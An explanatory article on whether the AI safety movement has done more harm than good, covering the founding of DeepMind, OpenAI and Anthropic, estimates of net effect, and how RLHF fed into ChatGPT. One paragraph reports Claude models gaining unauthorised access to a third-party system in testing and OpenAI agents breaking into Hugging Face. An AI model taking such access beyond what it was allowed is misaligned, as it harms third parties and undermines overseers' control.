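# Arguments that the AI safety movement has done more harm than good

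## What does it mean to say that the AI safety movement is net negative?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners, policy groups and company staff whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future. The movement began small. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its founders believed that a few very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without anyone's help or permission, and that they should work quietly in case publicity set off a race. People now argue about AI safety in public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*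 quotes the US Defense Department's response to the uproar, a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement, at first mostly about global poverty, that supplies much of AI safety's money and many of its people.

Critics who call the AI safety movement "net negative" think that, counting all its effects, the world is worse than it would have been without the movement. Other critics think only that it is useless. The people who hold the first view, or something close to it, agree on little else. They include technology investors, libertarian journalists, scholars of algorithmic bias, and a fair number of people who work on AI safety themselves.

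### Who belongs to the movement

It is easy to tell whether most people and organisations belong to the AI safety movement. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), names typical employers in the field, including Apollo, Redwood and METR, which study and test AI models; the research institutes RAND, GovAI and Epoch; and the British government's AI Security Institute. The movement also includes training programmes, university groups and conferences, many of which the grantmaker's team pays for. That team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Texas Public Radio separates "effective altruists", who mostly fund the work, from "safetyists", who do the research and campaign for regulation, but both groups share an aim and are part of the movement.

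The grantmaker's list also includes Anthropic's safety teams, which is a problem because Anthropic builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Some of its staff study how to make those systems safe. Others do capabilities research, which makes the systems more capable, because they think it helps safety. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have that company at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong, and that Anthropic's part in the race makes extinction more likely and would make it happen sooner.

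Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the movement, mocked this blurring of roles in an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might tire of protest and become a coal baron. The AI researcher Daniel Filan made a similar comparison in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts (McLean, 2024). If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

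Whether the movement has been net negative can depend on who counts as part of it. If only non-profits, academics and campaigners count, its record is mostly papers, tests, training courses and lobbying, and it is responsible for Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI only to the extent that it helped bring the company about. If safety-minded company staff count whatever their job, the movement is responsible for a share of everything Anthropic has done to speed up AI, and for a share of whatever good the company has done. Defining membership by main aim would include the dozens of people Samin mentions but exclude their many colleagues who just wanted a good job in technology. It would also exclude the companies, because they have investors and customers as well as a mission.

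One weakness of that test is that motives are hard to see. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, said that outsiders cannot easily tell how far to trust stated motives when those motives keep leading to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power. But any boundary has to apply to the movement's benefits as well as its harms. A critic who blames the movement for the AI companies must also credit it with their safety teams and their founders' public warnings, and a defender who claims credit for the safety teams must accept some blame for the race.

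Members of the AI safety movement disagree about who belongs to it. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who sees the community splitting into camps, one of which wants to "safely" race to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in every domain). Most of effective altruism's money and influence is in that camp, according to the post, and its writer has stopped identifying with effective altruism as a result. So someone who calls the movement net negative may well be a member criticizing the rest of it.

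### A counterfactual, a list of effects and a standard of value

To call anything net negative is to make a comparison, and the comparison needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the movement, or one of its actions, had not existed. Nobody can observe that. Take the safety-minded staff out of the AI companies and other people might do the same work a little later. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, expects just that. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview for the careers organisation's podcast, Karnofsky guessed that if everyone who thinks AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would snap up the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly and still thinks that such a walkout would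 do harm on balance. Samin looks at the same employees and reaches the opposite view. (Karnofsky is not a neutral party. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in it.)

The date at which the imagined world diverges from the real one also matters. If the movement had disappeared in 2005, some of today's leading AI companies might never have been founded, or might have had different founders. All of them existed by 2023, so removing the movement then would not change how they were founded.

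Anyone making the claim also needs to list the effects they are counting, since no one manages to count them all. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), a forum post, is one of the fuller attempts. It has eight entries, and readers soon proposed more. The entries include bad regulation, political polarisation, a false sense of security, and safety work accidentally speeding up AI progress.

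The claim also needs a standard for what makes a world better or worse, for whom, and over how long. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, all lives count, including the lives of people who may never be born, so the far future can outweigh everything happening now.

Suppose a safety charity trains a researcher, who joins an AI company and devises a method that makes its models both better behaved and more useful. The better behaviour reduces risk by 3 points on an arbitrary scale. The added usefulness brings powerful AI a year closer, which leaves less time to prepare and raises risk by 5 points. Overall, risk rises by 2 points, so training the researcher did more harm than good.

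The total can change even when the facts about what the researcher did stay the same. Suppose the counterfactual is different, and an ordinary product engineer would have found the useful half of the method within weeks, but nobody would have bothered with the other half. The 5 points of harm would have happened anyway, so they no longer count, and the researcher's work scores +3. The total also changes if the original counterfactual stays but the list of effects grows. If the method also gave a government the confidence to set up a testing agency, worth 4 points, the total becomes +2. Finally, the counterfactual and the list could both stay as they were while the standard changes, so that the welfare of people alive today carries most of the weight. Getting new medicines a year early, a benefit previously too small to count beside the fate of all future generations, might then be worth 6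 points, which would make the total +4.

The standard of value also influences which effects people list in the first place. Jamie Harris, commenting on Schmied's post, suggested that safety work might have delayed AI's benefits or drawn talent and money away from better uses. Schmied answered that the delay was unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which holds that the long-run future matters most. Harris replied that the post had not made that perspective clear, and Schmied agreed that it should have. The delay that Schmied left out is the main complaint of many people outside the movement.

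### The record to date and the next action

Whether the movement has done more harm than good is a separate question from whether more of it would do harm. The first is about the total effect so far, including events nobody can now undo, while the second is about the effect of adding one more grant, hire or law now. If the worst thing the movement ever did was to help start the leading AI companies, closing its research institutes tomorrow would leave those companies running and might only remove people who are trying to contain the damage. A good record wouldn't show that the next project will do good either, because the most useful work may already have been done, or the field may since have filled up with people whose jobs depend on the companies.

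Someone can think the AI safety movement may have done harm and still support safety work. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, said of the AI safety community's track record that it "quite possibly has been harmful for the world", but also argued for more research on making AI systems hard to manipulate and for more safety experts who are independent of the companies. Samin distinguishes between types of work, advising people not to do capabilities research at Anthropic but offering no strong view on alignment research there (work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend).

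Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which all owe something to worry about AI safety, was probably bad. The true number may be higher, because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. The group is also small and unrepresentative. McLean held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, chose people partly for diversity of opinion, and could get nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field and a frequent target of the others' criticism. The doubts are more striking because everyone interviewed took the idea of existential danger from AI at least somewhat seriously.

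### Four arguments, internal and external

Four arguments make up most of the case against the movement, and each is either an internal or an external critique. An internal critique is a claim that the movement fails at its own goal of reducing catastrophic risk, while an external critique is a claim that the goal, or the weight the movement gives it, is wrong. People who work on AI safety can answer an external critique by defending their values, but if the facts behind an internal critique are right, they have no reason to carry on as before.

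Critics who say the movement contributed to the AI race are judging it by its own goal of reducing the risk from AI. They argue that worry about AI helped create the companies now competing to build the most powerful systems, and that safety research improved those companies' products, so the movement increased the risk.

The complaint that the AI safety movement delays benefits is external. Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, expect it to speed up medicine and raise living standards, and they see warnings and rules as obstacles to that. Many of them also think the danger of AI is overblown, as the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a widely read 2023 essay. But the complaint doesn't depend on this view, because someone could accept that the movement lowers the risk a little and still think that delaying cures does more harm than the lower risk does good.

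Another external critique is that the movement's talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Texas Public Radio attributes this view to some members of the AI ethics camp, in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru is a prominent voice.

The argument that the movement serves large companies can be external or internal. Its best-known form is regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. An objection to high prices and lost competition is external. Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) makes an internal objection, contending that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated, which it treats as a failure of safety. Williams's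 *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) makes both kinds. Its complaint that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them is internal, while its complaint that they are too willing to hand the future to AI is external because it concerns their values.

None of the four requires bad faith, though much of the public quarrel is about motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls clearly false every version of the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms or capture their regulators. One reason Alexander gives is that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good answer to an accusation of lying, but it does not show that the warnings had good effects, since a sincere warning can still start a race or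 produce a law that suits the largest firms.

### The few stated estimates

Hardly anyone has put a number on the claim. The most widely circulated remark is Karnofsky's "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", which in the original interview answered a narrower question than whether the whole movement is net negative. Schmied used the quote to open the June 2026 list, a post about safety efforts doing harm, where it reads like a verdict on the whole movement from one of its most important funders.

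80,000 Hours recorded that conversation in July 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced the 51/49 figure when he asked whether someone could be 60% confident that a single, well-defined project would help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky replied that most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the next several billion years, and that anyone who feels confident of doing so is wrong. Research on detecting deceptive AI, for example, might draw effort away from a better approach or lead people to think the problem is solved. "Worse than 51/49" came at the end of this exchange and meant closer to even. Karnofsky then put the odds at 50% plus a very small amount, which still makes good slightly more likely than harm.

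The uncertainty comes largely from the standard used to judge the work. When Wiblin proposed judging it by how it would look in 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky broadly accepted that 60–40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks. Wiblin had added that most projects will probably make no difference, so the 60–40 describes only those that do. Karnofsky also said that handing out bed nets against malaria would be close to 50–50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. He sees a further difficulty with AI, because for nearly any goal in the field some other coalition is working towards the opposite.

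Wiblin then asked about doubling every kind of safety work at once. Karnofsky said the odds of that doing good would probably be better than 51 to 49, because noise falls as the sample grows. This is true if the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose there are 2,500 projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected total is 2,500 × 0.02, or 50 units of good. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that total, is also about 50 units, so the total is positive roughly 84% of the time. But if every project depends on the same assumption, for example that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, they all succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 51%. Karnofsky supposed that the projects are at least partly independent, which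 critics in effect deny when they trace most of the movement's effects to a few AI companies.

Schmied's own estimate, given in a footnote, does cover the whole movement's record so far. It puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive at "maybe 60%", with "very low credal resilience", meaning that a little more evidence or thought could easily change it. Schmied says this is not a properly considered view. Even a firm 60% would leave the main question open, because it gives the probability of a good result but not the size of the possible benefit or harm. If the movement had a 60% chance of having cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of having raised it by two, it would probably have helped, but its expected effect would be to raise the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

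## Did worry about AI risk lead to the founding of the leading AI companies?

The charge that the AI safety movement helped start the AI race is mostly about three companies. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in 2015, and a group of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. People who feared a catastrophe from AI were involved in some way with all three. Fear of AI may have motivated a founder, or founders may have met investors at the movement's events. The movement's donors may also have funded the companies, and its members may have gone to work there.

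Some of these kinds of help are easier to replace than others. A start-up that loses one investor can often find another, but it would not exist if its founders had never had the idea.

The fullest hostile account is Landau-Taylor's (2025) essay in Palladium magazine, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that the movement inspired people to build superintelligence by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful. He compares this with environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants. The essay is a polemic, but it makes specific claims, and a lawsuit has since made public many of the documents needed to check those about OpenAI.

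### DeepMind

According to Landau-Taylor, DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, who was also a donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the organisation of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Another important early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Landau-Taylor calls him the most important donor to the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays.

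If this is right, the movement gave DeepMind a useful meeting and some of its first money. Landau-Taylor goes further and says that DeepMind "relied on" the rationalists for its early funding, which is harder to establish. Thiel was a professional investor who often met founders, so DeepMind might have reached him, or someone like him, another way. But a company that hoped to build human-level AI was an odd investment around 2010, and perhaps only people who already took the idea seriously would have funded it. The meeting alone is not enough to decide between these possibilities. DeepMind had little need for the movement's money after Google bought it.

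### OpenAI's founders and their motives

Much more is public about OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its non-profit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. According to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims, so the court never ruled on which account of the founding was true. The witnesses also had a lot at stake. Musk owns a rival AI company, xAI, and ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports the judge's remark that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he complained of.

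The emails written at the time are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were not yet trying to win a lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it almost certainly wasn't. In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning a rule requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

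Musk's emails from 2015 also suggest that worry about AI risk helped lead to OpenAI's founding. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) describes one from November in which Musk told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he ought to act on it. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. It also reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of that exchange.

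Fear of AI was part of the founders' motive, but only some of that fear was distinctive of the AI safety movement, which mainly worries that AI will escape everyone's control. Musk and Altman worried at least as much that a single company would control it. Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind", meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and in February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Someone could hold that view without knowing anything about AI alignment, much as people worry about monopolies in oil or news.

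William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said in his opening statement that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google (*Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That claim helped his clients, but *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) also concluded that the trial had revealed that OpenAI was founded partly to overtake Google, a leader in AI. Rivalry and fear are hard to separate in the emails, because Musk thought it would be a disaster if DeepMind won.

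Landau-Taylor gives a simpler account, in which Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired the founding team and the more immediate cause was a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever both signed an open letter on AI safety there and co-founded OpenAI months later, so the order of events fits. But none of the 2015 emails in the archive mentions Yudkowsky or the conference, and Musk told the court that the turning point was his argument with Page. The influence was probably less direct. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set out the case for AI as an existential danger, and by 2015 they were using its ideas without needing to cite it.

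Not everyone who worried about AI supported the plan. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. The message linked to a critical post on the blog Scott Alexander wrote at the time. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". A few months later, while asking the chipmaker Nvidia for a supercomputer, Musk wrote that he hoped OpenAI was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

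This exchange complicates the idea that the movement blundered into founding OpenAI, since some people in and around it saw the danger and objected. It also supports Landau-Taylor's complaint that the harm was foreseeable. He says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness of AI risk might inspire people to speed up AI research. Both agreed this was plausible, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm.

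### OpenAI's money and staff

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. If membership in the movement depends on a person's main aim, this was probably not the movement's money, because he was also running Tesla and SpaceX. But the movement's ideas had clearly reached him. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), he says he would not have given his money, time or energy if OpenAI had not been a non-profit developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

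Open Philanthropy's money certainly mattered to OpenAI. According to Landau-Taylor, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder, Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board in return. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time, though small beside Microsoft's later $10 billion deal. In a July 2017 memo published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. In August, as the founders argued about control, Musk, OpenAI's biggest donor, told his financial adviser to keep holding back his usual $5 million quarterly donation, which gave OpenAI good reason to value another donor.

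The grant also came with some pressure on OpenAI to remain a non-profit. In a September 2017 email, later a trial exhibit, Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, passed on news from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. This account is third-hand, and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 anyway. Still, anyone who counts the grant as help for a future AI giant should also count this apparent attempt to keep OpenAI a non-profit. The board seat later went to Helen Toner, a former employee of Karnofsky's, who took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

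Idealism helped OpenAI hire people for less. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he admitted in his draft that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, listed the founding team's terms as a $275,000 salary plus some stock in Y Combinator. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of that team, about $1.25 million a year. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counter-offers. He said the team was joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

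It is less clear that fear of extinction attracted them. The drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs promise to benefit humanity and spread AI widely, but they don't mention safety. An idealistic researcher who thought extinction was science fiction could have joined happily. The movement contributed to hiring more through its conferences. Landau-Taylor says that from 2015 leaders of AI companies spoke and recruited at EA Global, the main effective altruist conference, with the support of the movement's leaders, and that the practice became contentious only in 2022.

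Landau-Taylor writes that Musk left OpenAI in 2018 "allegedly" to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla. The trial exhibits point instead to a dispute over control. Musk had wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI with a majority of the shares, and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused. They told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which was the argument he had used against Google, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator.

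### Anthropic

Four years later, a similar distrust of Altman helped lead Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of their colleagues to leave OpenAI and found Anthropic. The company had all four links to the movement. Landau-Taylor says that the founders justified it with rationalist ideas about alignment, and that it soon received a $500 million investment from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband and once Dario's roommate, left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Safety-minded engineers were keen to join Anthropic, and many of the movement's leading figures encouraged them.

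Landau-Taylor exaggerates when he writes that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household "controls" Anthropic, since Dario Amodei is its chief executive and it has a board and outside investors. But his main point about the company is hard to dispute, because it is difficult to imagine Anthropic starting as it did without the AI safety movement.

The effect of founding Anthropic is harder to judge, because its founders were already building advanced AI. Without Anthropic, most of them would probably have kept doing so at OpenAI or elsewhere. Their departure created another competitor and took some of the most safety-minded people out of OpenAI, and either change could have done good or harm.

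Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone, which provided offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he explained the decision to close them. He thought that alignment ideas, effective altruism and the rationalists had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world without the three companies, "though I also feel quite uncertain here".

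People who quote this often leave out the last part. Habryka also suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his community become more professional and less like the one he had enjoyed, and people are good at finding clever reasons for that kind of feeling. I don't think this invalidates his judgement, since he had spent almost a decade building the community and had good reason to think well of it. But his judgement was still an informed impression, which is how he presented it.

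### The case for having careful developers at the frontier

The usual defence of these companies, made in Altman's first email, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for people who take the danger seriously to be among those who build it. They can spend more on safety, warn governments with some authority, and set an example that competitors feel they have to follow. This defence works only if other companies would probably have built it almost as soon without them, and if the careful developers behave differently enough to make up for the extra competition they bring.

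Habryka doubted the second point early. In the same messages, he summed up Anthropic's plan as being the good guys, doing a lot of capabilities research to get a seat at the table, and then being more reasonable than everyone else when it mattered. He said the plan was not "inherently doomed", but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the people who had run FTX. Without that trust, in his view, Anthropic was only adding another player to an arms race.

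The companies now have a longer record, and it is mixed. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real third-party system during a cybersecurity test, and widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. The incident happened in January, so the company took eight months to find and disclose it. OpenAI had a more serious incident that summer, when a swarm of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, attributes Anthropic's better record partly to luck, and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging.

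Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month complicates both sides' arguments. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his statement, which says that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well. Yet he accuses both companies of racing to superintelligence. He says people at Anthropic believe that they must do it themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. If Coxon is right, greater awareness of the risk has changed how Anthropic's staff think much more than what the company does.

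But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to talk up the company's technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

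The argument Coxon heard at Anthropic in 2026 was much the same as Altman's in 2015, with OpenAI now in Google's place. Any newcomer who distrusts the current leaders can use it, and each new company gives the next one another competitor to distrust. The founders' fear of a race therefore helped to produce one, though the argument may still be right, since a rival really may be careless.

The most prominent attack on the defence came on 8 October 2026 from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In an open letter to researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio 2026), he rejects the claim that each company must win the AI race because only it will use AI morally. He concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the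 companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model.

Bengio also says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. He suggests that people at the companies may be doing the same, and the temptation has since grown. By the time CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview with him after Anthropic's stock market listing, many Anthropic employees had become millionaires or even billionaires.

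Bengio has his own interest in this, because he is recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He tells his readers that it lacks time and people like them. His letter is also about what staff should do next, and he could be right about that even if founding the companies was a good idea in 2015 or 2021. Karnofsky's objection to a walkout, that others would quickly replace the staff who left, still needs an answer. Part of the answer may be that people who leave can still do useful work. Benton, for instance, was about to start testing companies' models from outside, at METR.

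The best recent evidence for the defence is that the companies' leaders have begun to ask for restraint. Bengio says that Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own at the UN Security Council. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started work on a shared standards body. Even Coxon thinks agreements among American companies to slow down have become more feasible. Such agreements would presumably be harder to reach if the leaders thought the danger was imaginary. But Bengio is unimpressed, and says the chief executives do not act like people who believe they have a choice. Whether he is right will depend on what they agree to and whether they keep to it.

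### Influence and necessity

The emails show that worry about AI influenced OpenAI. Its founders wrote privately about the danger before they had a product to sell, and their worry affected how they designed the organisation. The influence on Anthropic was even stronger. The case that such worry influenced DeepMind is narrower and rests mostly on one introduction and some early investment.

None of this shows that the companies would not have existed without the worry. The confident statements on the subject at the trial all came from people with a reason to make them. Musk's lawyer told the jury that without Musk there would be no OpenAI. Musk testified that he would have started a non-profit AI lab with or without Altman and Brockman. But Altman had proposed the project to Musk and might have gone ahead with other backers. Altman's early list of people to govern the lab also included Bill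 Gates and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

Worry about AI can also keep people out of the field. TechSpot reports that Musk told lawyers he put off launching his own AI company until 2023 because he feared it might do more harm than good. He later decided that this had been "naïve", since others would build AGI whether he took part or not. Nobody knows how many other people the movement permanently deterred, because companies that were never founded can't be counted.

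Habryka noticed that people concerned about AI risk were responsible for a large share of progress towards AGI, and he took this as a sign that their concern had contributed to that progress. He thought it less likely, but possible, that these people were simply unusually clever or open to strange ideas, in which case many of them might have ended up building AI even if nobody had warned them about it.

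The technology might have been developed without the movement, even if a particular company would not have existed. In his July 2017 memo, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. Both labs belonged to ordinary technology companies that did not need the movement's money. In early 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale.

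## Did safety research itself speed up AI?

Karpathy worried that the research OpenAI published would mostly help Google. Some people in the AI safety movement have a similar worry about work by OpenAI's safety researchers. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe developed it as a first step towards controlling much more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success after its November 2022 launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

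### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. A model that does this well may not do what a user asks. Given a question, it may add more questions, as a web page might. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions much better.

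The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to a set of prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

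chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

In the last stage the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so a modest amount of human judgement could guide a lot of training. But the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that pursues it too hard may find answers that score well and read badly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, so that training pushed up this quantity:

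score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability of the answer under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

RLHF can serve both safety and sales because customers and safety researchers want many of the same things from an answer. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They used RLHF to train InstructGPT, mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, a gain in honesty that businesses would also pay for. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased. Where the goals conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful, the team put helpfulness first in training and left the harder choices for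 later.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he always expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He was more interested in methods that might follow, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Those methods also required a model to learn from slow, expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that impractical, and RLHF was a way to show that it could work.

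The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, then led a team that applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Some team members later built InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory.

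Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, wrote the fullest critical history of what followed, *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026). He recalls that in 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Schulman gave a safety reason for it, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, as Ngo understands it, along with ideas from InstructGPT. Someone who was on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

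A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's history, remembers telling the people involved that the honesty argument was obviously a poor reason to expect the project to help. Ngo does not remember whether the ChatGPT team defended the launch on safety grounds. He suspects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't.

### The safety case for bigger models

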